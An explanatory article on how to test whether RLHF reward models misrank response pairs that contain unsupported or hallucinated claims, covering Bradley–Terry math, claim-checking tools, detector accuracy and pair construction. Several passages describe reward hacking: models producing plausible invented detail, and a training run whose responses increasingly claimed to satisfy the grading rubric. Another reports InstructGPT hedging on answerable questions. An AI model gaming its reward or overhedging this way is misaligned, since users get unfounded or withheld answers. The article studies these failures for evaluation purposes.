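# Whether reward models rank responses correctly when the responses contain unsupported content

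## Reward models, RLHF and unsupported content

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models because human raters cannot keep up with the number of responses a training run produces. The score stands in for a rater's judgement, so it is useful only if better responses get higher scores. Unsupported content is any statement in a response that the available evidence does not back, whether that evidence is the prompt, a source text or something outside both. It is hard to score correctly because an invented detail can read as well as a real one, and a rater who does not look it up has no reason to mark the response down.

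### From preferences to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The third step produces the trained model, which many papers call the policy. The base model is the model that a test compares it with, usually the checkpoint from before the third step.

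OpenAI's InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of its language model GPT-3, is the best-known early example of RLHF. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts.

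To turn pairs into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For each pair the training loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If the response that the rater chose leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. Nothing in the loss refers to truth or evidence. If the raters did not check a claim, their labels carry no penalty for inventing it.

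### Why only order and spacing count

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference, and so the predicted preference, where it was. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general result: adding any term that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best trained model. The reason shows up in the objective that RLHF maximises,

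$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model from which training starts, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number β sets the price of moving. The model that maximises this gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing that expression for two responses to the same prompt gives

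$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

and only the difference in scores is left. That difference can do a lot of work. Ouyang and colleagues got their best human ratings with β around 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, a lead of just 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁵, or about 150. (A real training run stops short of this optimum, but this is the direction in which it pushes.)

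Other training algorithms also use differences between scores. In GRPO, a widely used one, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore give the same training signal as 101, 102 and 103. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, therefore argue that a reward should put responses to a prompt in the right order, with gaps that reflect how much better one response is than another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the language model is likely to write.

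A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another gives no information about which response is better. Each test item therefore has to be a comparison pair, meaning two responses to the same prompt.

### Scalar, generative and implicit rewards

The reward model described so far is scalar, meaning that it is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number. A generative reward model writes text instead. It gets the prompt and usually both responses, often reasons about them, and then names the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal trained model so that the reward appears as β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and therefore cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They then fit the language model directly to the preference pairs.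 The trained model has an implicit reward, which anyone can calculate from the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to a response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) groups implicit rewards with scalar ones because both give a number without a written critique.

These types of reward model can all rank a pair of responses, so the same test applies to each. It is less settled which type ranks best. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on reward-model benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data, and the generative one ranked responses clearly better. Most of its lead disappeared when they converted its verdicts to scores and used those scores for training. Generative verdicts can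 also be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which is impossible with scalar scores.

### Four ways for a statement to be wrong

"Unsupported" is easy to confuse with "false", and a test that mixes them up will count good responses as bad. Take a short invented passage with one deliberate mistake in it:

> The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. Construction began in 1882, and the bridge opened in 1898.

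The bridge really opened in 1890. Suppose a user supplies the passage and asks when the bridge opened and who designed it.

| Candidate answer | Against the passage | Against the world | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." | absent | true | unsupported by the source |
| "It opened in 1890." | contradicted | true | contradicted by the source |
| "It opened in 1898." | backed | false | false about the world |
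| "It carries trains across the Firth of Forth." | backed | true | true but irrelevant |
| "Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it." | absent | false | unsupported and false |
| "I can't tell from the passage who designed it." | correct | – | none (abstention) |

Faithfulness means that the supplied text supports a response, and factuality means that the response is correct about the world. The two standards rank the answers about the opening date in opposite orders. If the user wants a summary of the passage, "1898" is the right answer, but if the user wants to know when the bridge opened, the right answer is "1890". A reward model that scores "1890" higher is therefore wrong only if the test measures faithfulness, so the test has to specify its standard before anyone looks at the scores.

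Irrelevance is the easiest of these faults to miss, because an irrelevant claim can still be supported by evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined a training method whose reward counts any supported claim as correct, even if it is off topic. The resulting model included irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it wrote.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) draws an older, partly overlapping distinction between two kinds of hallucination, the common name for made-up content. In closed-domain hallucinations, a model told to use only a given text adds information that is not in it, while in open-domain ones, a model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to a particular text. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, the source text and the response are enough to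 verify a closed-domain hallucination, so a filter could in principle remove it. Checking an open-domain one requires evidence from elsewhere.

Early figures on closed-domain and open-domain hallucination are encouraging but dated. On closed-domain tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from RLHF, because InstructGPT was also fine-tuned on human-written answers before it was trained against the reward model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 by 29 percentage points at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and by 19 at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI had also used GPT-4 to produce training data on closed-domain hallucinations for its reward model. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in a response, rewrote the response without them and checked the rewrite.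 If the rewrite passed, it was paired with the original as a training comparison. GPT-4 was also one of the graders for the closed-domain measurement, so some of the 29 points may reflect agreement with how GPT-4 classifies hallucinations.

### When abstention is the best answer

The passage in the Forth Bridge example doesn't name a designer. If the user wants only what the passage supports, declining to answer that half of the question is better than giving either the true names or the false one. Declining is also better on a question about the world when the model is too unsure of its answer, and the threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake. One reward that Amatya and colleagues describe gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an explicit non-attempt and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p gets an average reward of 3p − 1 for answering, which exceeds 1 only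 when p is above two-thirds, so it should abstain when p is lower.

Abstaining is also an error when the evidence contains the answer. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions to raters were the cause. They had told raters to reward epistemic humility, so raters may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. A reward model can therefore overrate caution as well as invented content.

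### The question, and why these errors cost more than others

A test of whether a reward model orders a pair of responses correctly needs a reference judge, which is the human, model or checking procedure whose verdict the test treats as correct. Agreement is the share of comparison pairs that the reward model orders as the reference judge does. Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy in the same way, as the probability that the difference between its scores for two responses has the same sign as the difference in true reward.

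The question is then whether agreement is lower on pairs in which at least one response has unsupported content than on pairs in which neither does:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement}(\text{pairs without}) - \text{agreement}(\text{pairs with})$$

A positive Δ means that the reward model ranks responses less reliably when unsupported content is present. The agreement rate on those pairs alone is much less informative, because people often disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Its reward models agreed with the raters whose preferences they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and with other raters 69.6% of the time. A reward model that agrees with raters on 70% of pairs with unsupported content might be doing worse on those pairs than on others, or it might be doing equally well on both.

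Even a small Δ can matter, because an average over pairs counts every mistake equally, while the exponential in the formula for the best trained model puts the most weight on the highest scores, including those that are too high. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into true acceptability and a spurious part, and gives a small example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. Specific detail is a plausible spurious part. Detail may often have accompanied knowledge in the responses that raters compared, but that link breaks once a model learns to produce detail whether or not it has the knowledge. Getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

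In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out how much the location of a reward model's errors matters. They assume that true quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution but are partly in the wrong order. Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the best 30% of responses, another reverses the worst 30%, and both order the rest correctly. Both agree with the true order on 91% of random pairs, since they misorder only pairs in which both responses are in the reversed part (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). As β shrinks and training optimizes the reward more strongly, the model trained with the second reward model approaches a quality of 1, while the one trained with the first approaches 0.7, because responses of that quality now get the highest score.

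Best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, shows the same thing without any training. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and the correct ones average 1 point higher. If the wrong answers' scores spread more widely, they eventually win among the top scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives an approximate crossover point,

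$$n^{\star} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.3, the reward model orders 73% of correct–wrong pairs properly and the crossover comes at about 260 samples. With σ_w = 1.5 it still orders 71% properly, and the crossover comes at about 7. Two points of agreement hide most of the difference between a reward that survives heavy selection and one that does not.

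The choice of responses in the pairs matters for the same reason. During RLHF, the reward model scores only the responses that the model in training writes to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading when those responses differ greatly from the trained model's own. A reward model might correctly rank the benchmark responses that contain unsupported content, yet overrate the unsupported content that a model learns to write when trained with it.

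## Marking which responses contain unsupported content

The difference Δ compares agreement on two groups of pairs. To sort pairs into these groups, a tester must first mark whether each response contains unsupported content. This mark doesn't determine which of two responses is better, because a response with one invented detail may still be better than a vague one.

Marking mistakes make Δ look smaller than it is. Let a be the share of pairs in the "with" group that really have unsupported content, and b the share of pairs in the "without" group that have it too. If misplaced pairs behave like the rest of the group they truly belong to, then

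$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (a-b)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. So a test may find almost no gap only because its marker is poor. The real loss could be larger than the formula gives, since the errors a marker misses are probably subtle, and a reward model may well miss them too.

### Checking a response claim by claim

The usual way to mark a long response is to split it into short claims and check each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method beyond biographies and replaced Wikipedia with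 Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then changed which claims get checked.

1. A language model goes through the response sentence by sentence, with a little of the surrounding text in view, and writes out the claims in each one. Every claim has to make sense alone, so "he" becomes a name.
2. The model leaves out whatever nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and fiction. What remains are claims about a single event or state, with the times, places and other qualifiers that pin it down.
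3. Each claim goes into Google as a search query, and the procedure keeps the titles and text snippets of up to ten results.
4. A second model call compares the claim with those results. The claim is supported if the results back every part of it, contradicted if they contradict any part, and inconclusive if evidence for some part is missing or the results conflict.
5. The procedure combines the labels into a score for the response.

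If step 2 lists trivial claims, they inflate the supported count because they nearly always pass. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's claim lists included items such as "3.2 is a number", and that SAFE turned one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that the museum is a place. Three human raters preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's 93% of the time.

A claim marked "unsupported" in step 4 is not necessarily false. The mark means that one particular search found no backing for the claim. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims against the search results, 176 were supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label. In that sample, 89% of the claims under the label merely lacked evidence, and for another 5% the search results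 conflicted. For example, VeriScore marked as unsupported a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, and a long search by hand found nothing for or against the claim. A factuality test should therefore keep the contradicted and inconclusive labels separate.

### One response, scored

Suppose a user asks for a short account of the Forth Bridge and gets this invented answer:

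> The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it, and it opened in 1890 after twelve years of building. Baker rode the first train across it every New Year's Day. Quebec has a cantilever bridge too, but the Forth Bridge is lovelier.

| Claim | Search results | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. | back it | supported |
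| Fowler and Baker designed the Forth Bridge. | back it | supported |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | back it | supported |
| The Forth Bridge took twelve years to build. | contradict it (1882 to 1890) | unsupported |
| Baker rode the first train across every New Year's Day. | nothing either way | unsupported |
| Quebec has a cantilever bridge. | back it | supported, but irrelevant |
| The Forth Bridge is lovelier. | – | dropped as opinion |

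If T is the number of claims and S the number of supported ones, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

with F1@K set to 0 when S is 0. P is precision. R is recall, and K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Here T = 6 and S = 4, so precision is 0.67. With K = 8, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is 0.57. With K = 4, recall is 1 and F1@K is 0.8.

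Nobody knows the right K, and researchers choose it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the models tested in that domain, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower. The choice can change scores substantially. *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-4 Turbo's score on one benchmark as 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Amatya and colleagues rescored one fixed set of biographies and got 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29.

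The right measure for sorting responses is T − S, the number of unsupported claims, or that number as a share of T. F1@K is meant for comparing models and is wrong for sorting responses because it also penalizes low recall. The answer "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890." contains nothing unsupported, but with K = 8 its recall is 0.125 and its F1@K is 0.22, far below that of the answer with two unsupported claims.

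Abstentions need a separate rule because they may have no claims, which leaves precision undefined. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average. Amatya and colleagues give any response without claims a precision of zero, which gave one model that often answered in a word or so an average precision of 0.10 instead of 0.78. An abstention has no unsupported content, but grouping it with the clean answers mixes the question of whether a reward model penalises invention with the question of whether it accepts a refusal. Putting abstentions in their own group keeps these questions separate.

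The Quebec claim counts towards S although nobody asked about Quebec. In an extreme case from Amatya and colleagues, a model was asked to write a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information on him, then described what garden designers do. The search results supported nearly all of its claims, so relevance needs to be marked separately. Automatic relevance marks are also unreliable. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model remove irrelevant claims, human annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

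### Labels for whole responses and for spans

Asking a person for one verdict on the whole response takes much less work than asking for a label on every sentence, but people seem to judge the overall impression. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models label every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They combined the labels for each summary using either a strict rule, under which one bad sentence fails the summary, or a plain average, and compared the results with the human verdict on the whole summary. On two benchmarks, the average tracked the human verdicts better than the strict rule did, whichever model did the labelling. On the other two, it did so for three of the five models, which is weaker evidence.

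The same authors then looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer checked a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed half of them as errors on one benchmark and 77% to 89% on the other three. If a tester sorts responses by human verdicts like these, long and mostly correct responses with one invented sentence will tend to end up in the clean group.

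Language models that give whole-response verdicts disagree even more about when to mark a response. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the same 1,000 summaries. Claude marked 25.5% as hallucinated, and GPT-5.2 marked none. With GPT-5.2 as the marker, the "with" group would have been empty, leaving no Δ to compute. Human reviewers found that GPT-5.2 gave high faithfulness scores even to summaries with small factual errors.

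Span labels, which mark the exact unsupported words, keep the most information. The standard collection is RAGTruth, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024). It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and the model is supposed to answer from them. Six models wrote its 17,790 responses, which answer everyday questions, summarize news, or describe businesses from structured data. Two annotators read each response, highlighted every span that the documents did not support, and classed it as a conflict with the documents or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. They found at least one such span in 43% of responses, including about 30% of the answers and summaries and 69% of the business descriptions. They agreed more often on whether a response contained any error (91.8% of responses) than on which spans were wrong (78.8% of spans).

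The span labels can also be used to apply different standards. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the documents don't mention it, the annotators mark the span as baseless but also tag it as possibly true. A faithfulness test still counts such spans as unsupported, while a factuality test has to check them against other sources. The choice of standard can change whether humans or models appear to write better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that checks against the source alone penalise human writers more than models, because people more often add outside context deliberately and models more often make it up.

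RAGTruth also leaves some unsupported content unmarked. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a refined set of labels that differs from the original in 1,546 cases, including 676 where the original had no marked span. One source text said that 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill, but a model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The newly marked spans were most often generalisations that went further than the source. Some of RAGTruth's "clean" responses therefore contain the small, plausible errors that a test of reward models should include.

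### Does one minor detail count?

Under the strict rule, a response counts as containing unsupported content if it has even one unsupported claim or span, however minor. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this rule to the question-answering part of RAGTruth and labels 1,706 of 5,767 responses as hallucinated, but notes that the rule ignores how serious each span is. The rule follows from the definition of faithfulness, and nobody has to decide which unsupported content is minor.

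Min and colleagues object that all-or-nothing labels discard too much information. A response with two-thirds of its facts supported and one with a tenth both fail, although the first is far more accurate. Longer responses are also more likely to fail this strict rule. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a response with 5 claims fails 23% of the time and one with 25 claims fails 72% of the time. Real data in RAGTruth show a similar pattern, with more marked spans in longer responses. The strict rule therefore sorts responses partly by length, so if a reward model tends to score long responses higher or lower, that tendency affects Δ.

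The rule doesn't work for long responses from a weak model, because hardly any of them would count as clean. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote biographies averaging 12 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims.

A tester can loosen the rule by sorting responses by their share of unsupported claims or by unsupported spans per hundred words, or by counting only evident errors. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), an Arabic question-answering benchmark, has a separate label, "partial hallucination", for answers that deal with the main question correctly but add fabricated facts. The strict rule seems a sensible default for short answers, provided that the two groups have similar lengths. A share or density works better for long ones. In either case, storing the counts lets the tester recompute Δ under another threshold and check whether the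 gap remains. The tester should fix the main threshold before anyone sees the reward model's scores, so that nobody can tune it to produce a gap.

### How stable the marks are

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore while comparing training methods, and the results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use it to sort responses.

Claim extraction varies from run to run. Two scoring runs on the same responses returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. An unchanged response near the threshold can therefore switch groups, and under the strict rule one extra claim is enough. A tester who runs the extraction twice can at least count the responses that switch groups and set them aside. Extracting the claims once and reusing the list only hides the variation.

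The evidence source matters more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that answered at length (from 0.35 to 0.14 for the untrained one). The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly every claim that the article did. Using narrower evidence therefore mostly moves responses out of the clean group and seldom into it. Switching to the article also changed which trained models scored higher than the untrained one.

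*FactAlign* (2024) seems to contradict this. Its evaluation ran SAFE with a Wikipedia retriever instead of Google, and the counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with those from the Google version at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But a retriever can draw on Wikipedia articles other than the subject's own. A high correlation is also weak evidence that responses would stay on the same side of a fixed threshold. If every supported count fell by half, the correlation would be perfect, but many responses would change groups.

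For the human check, two of the authors labelled the same 300 claims, with the evidence in front of them and the automatic labels hidden. They agreed with each other on 78% of claims about web support. That is a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both of them judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims at all. On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. (These are the easier claims, since the ones that divided the annotators are left out. "Right" also means only that the evidence did not back the claim, because the annotators' "cannot tell" counts as unsupported.)

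These error rates compound under the strict rule. If responses have five claims each and the checker's errors are independent, a response whose claims are all accepted is actually clean with probability 0.97⁵, or 86%. A response with exactly one rejected claim actually has unsupported content with probability 1 − 0.35 × 0.97⁴, or 69%. That gives a = 0.69 and b = 0.14, so the measured Δ would be only 55% of the true one. With 25 claims, fewer than half of the responses that pass would be clean. Assuming independence probably overstates the problem, because errors tend to cluster in the same responses.

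The asymmetry suggests that human reviewers should focus on the rejected claims. If they recheck only those claims and get them right, a rises to nearly 1, and about 86% of Δ remains for five-claim responses. Rechecking the accepted claims would recover less of Δ and, in mostly accurate responses, take far more work.

### How accurate faithfulness detectors are

Checking a claim or response against a supplied text should be easier, because there is no search step that could fail. A faithfulness detector judges whether the text supports the claim or response. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported items that the detector accepts and the share of unsupported items that it rejects. Random guessing would score about 50% on this measure.

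On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines eleven human-labelled datasets, *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average balanced accuracy of 77.6% for the open model Qwen3-32B, ranging from 60% on expert questions to 90% on the easiest dataset. *GauntletScore* (2026) points out that two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but make different errors. A checker that accepts 95% of supported claims and catches 65% of unsupported ones scores 80%, and so does one that accepts 65% and catches 95%. When used to sort responses, the first leaves many that contain unsupported content in the group marked as free of it, while the second wrongly marks many good responses as containing it.

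In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested prompted general models on RAGTruth and trained a small detector by reinforcement learning. In the table, precision is the share of flagged responses that human annotators had marked, recall is the share of marked responses that a model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Source | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
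| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | Niu and colleagues | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | Niu and colleagues | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Yu and colleagues | 55.7% | 93.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | Yu and colleagues | 54.8% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted | Yu and colleagues | 45.0% | 98.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a detector | Yu and colleagues | 85.9% | 71.6% | 78.1% |

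The prompted models catch nearly all unsupported content, but they also flag far too many responses that have none. How much this matters depends on how common unsupported content is. Suppose 35% of responses have it, and the other response in each pair is clean and correctly marked. GPT-4o then gives a = 0.56 and b = 0.06, which preserves half of Δ. The trained detector misses more unsupported content but gives a = 0.86 and b = 0.14, which preserves 72%, so false alarms are a bigger problem here than misses.

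Oddly, the best F1 in the table dates from 2024. One reason may be that Yu and colleagues did not train on the business descriptions. Another is that some of the "false alarms" are probably real errors that the original annotators missed, as the refined RAGTruth labels suggest. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found something similar on two summarisation datasets. Two people re-judged every case in which GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the benchmark's label, and measured accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and 4 to 9 for Gemini. But rechecking only the disagreements can hardly lower a model's score, because it misses errors that the model and the label share, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

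Detectors have improved on hard cases. In *FaithBench* (2024), which collects summaries on which earlier detectors disagreed, every detector scored between 45% and 58%. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported 84% on the same benchmark for OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a better prompting method. But accuracy on one test doesn't carry over well to another. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports 90% for GPT-4o on the paper's own test set and 77% on an older one called FRANK. Locating an error is also much harder than noticing it. Yu and colleagues' best detector reached an F1 of 50% at marking the erroneous spans.

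A published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to a and b on a new set of responses, so the tester has to estimate them from a hand-labelled sample. Each response in the sample needs more than one annotator. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were about 77% accurate alone and 89% accurate where two of them agreed. After estimating a and b, the tester can divide the measured Δ by a − b to estimate the true Δ. If a = 0.86 and b = 0.14, a measured gap of 5 points corresponds to a true gap of about 7.

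## Building comparison pairs against a base model

The most direct source of pairs is the training run itself, because its responses are of the kind that the reward model has to score. The standard design has six steps:

1. The tester picks prompts that the training run did not use.
2. The trained model and the base model each write one response to every prompt, under the same sampling settings.
3. The tester marks each response for unsupported content without knowing which model wrote it.
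4. A random draw decides which response comes first.
5. The reward model and the reference judge independently pick the better response.
6. The tester records both picks for every pair.

Response order matters a lot for judges that read both responses together, but not for scalar reward models, which score one response at a time. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), three language models judged 294 pairs in both orders, and the same position won both times in roughly 15% to 24% of pairs, depending on the judge. If the trained model's response always came first, a lean towards the first position would look like a preference for the trained model. Randomizing the order turns that lean into noise, but the noise still lowers agreement between the judge and the reward model. If the judge goes by position on 16% of pairs and the reward model agrees with it on 80% of the rest, measured agreement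 is about 75%. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, but it identifies the pairs that depend on position.

Step 6 is easy to neglect. In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to running the whole test. They trained two small language models against a reward model, collected responses to 1,500 test prompts from before and after training, and had both the reward model and OpenAI's o3-mini choose between the two responses to each prompt. For the larger model, Mistral 7B, the reward model preferred the trained response on 69.2% of pairs and o3-mini on 68.4%. These win rates don't establish how often the two judges made the same choice. Agreement could be anywhere from 38% to 99%, depending on whether they favoured the trained model on the same prompts, and would be 57% if their choices were unrelated.

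### Which base model and which checkpoint

In early RLHF work, the base model was usually the supervised checkpoint, the model after fine-tuning on example answers but before any reinforcement learning. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used this checkpoint as the base model in *West-of-N*, a paper on making reward-model training data from the best and worst of many sampled responses. They tested the resulting reward models by training language models against them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on human summaries of Reddit posts, trained it further by reinforcement learning, and compared summaries from the two stages on 1,000 prompts.

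Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 and a small preference model, trained on separate human judgements, to pick the winner of each pair. They gave the small model each pair in a random order and gave GPT-4 both orders. When they compared two RL-trained models, they counted a pair as a draw if GPT-4's pick changed with the order. They didn't use the reward model as a judge because the trained model had been optimised against it. This suits a test of whether training improved the summaries, but testing whether the reward model ranks well requires comparing its picks with independent ones.

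More recent papers often start from an instruction-tuned release, which its developer may already have trained on preferences. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang and colleagues) does this. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) defines the base model as the model that training started from, whether or not it had earlier alignment training. Pairs built this way show only what the last training run changed. If the release already invented details, both responses will tend to contain invented details.

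Some comparisons use the term "base model" too loosely for this test. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to models trained without it, such as DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3. It also includes smaller models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These comparisons are relevant to whether reasoning models hallucinate more, but the models in each pair differ in much more than the influence of one reward model.

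The starting point can also change what the trained model writes. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning runs on science questions with a grading rubric as the reward. One started from supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers, and the other from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher gives feedback on the model's own outputs. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first run's responses for language about meeting the rubric or being correct, against 1.7% of the second's. Such claims are also unsupported content when nothing in the response backs them. They became more common during training, so pairs from an earlier checkpoint would have contained fewer of them.

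Pace and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also ran reinforcement learning for *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, but reported the checkpoint that did best on separate tasks. Their criterion is sensible for choosing a model to use, but for testing a reward model it tends to pass over the checkpoints that exploited the reward, where misranking matters most. The highest-reward checkpoint is therefore the better choice here. A very early checkpoint is also unsuitable because its responses hardly differ from the base model's, so many pairs end in a tie.

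### Temperature and length limits

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. At temperature T, the odds between two continuations are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to the right opening year for a bridge and 10% to a wrong one. It writes the wrong year in 10% of responses at T = 1, in about 4% at T = 0.7, and never at T = 0. Lowering the temperature therefore removes a model's occasional errors but keeps its confident ones. Pace and colleagues sampled at 0.7 both during reinforcement learning and from the supervised checkpoint. The training temperature is a good default because the pairs then resemble the responses the reward model scored in training.

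They also capped outputs at 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is enough for a summary of a Reddit post. On longer answers, a cap like this would cut off some of the unsupported content. Malik and colleagues give examples of factual errors deep inside long responses. If training has made one of the two models wordier, a cap also truncates that model's outputs more often than the other's.

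### Four groups of pairs

The marks on the two responses put each pair in one of four groups.

| Which response has unsupported content | What these pairs can show | What they cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | how well the reward model agrees with the judge in ordinary cases | how it treats unsupported content |
| Only the trained model's | whether it overrates unsupported content that the trained model writes | whether training caused that content |
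| Only the base model's | whether it marks the base model down for unsupported content | whether it noticed the content or just prefers the trained model's style |
| Both | whether it finds the less bad response | whether it would prefer a response with none |

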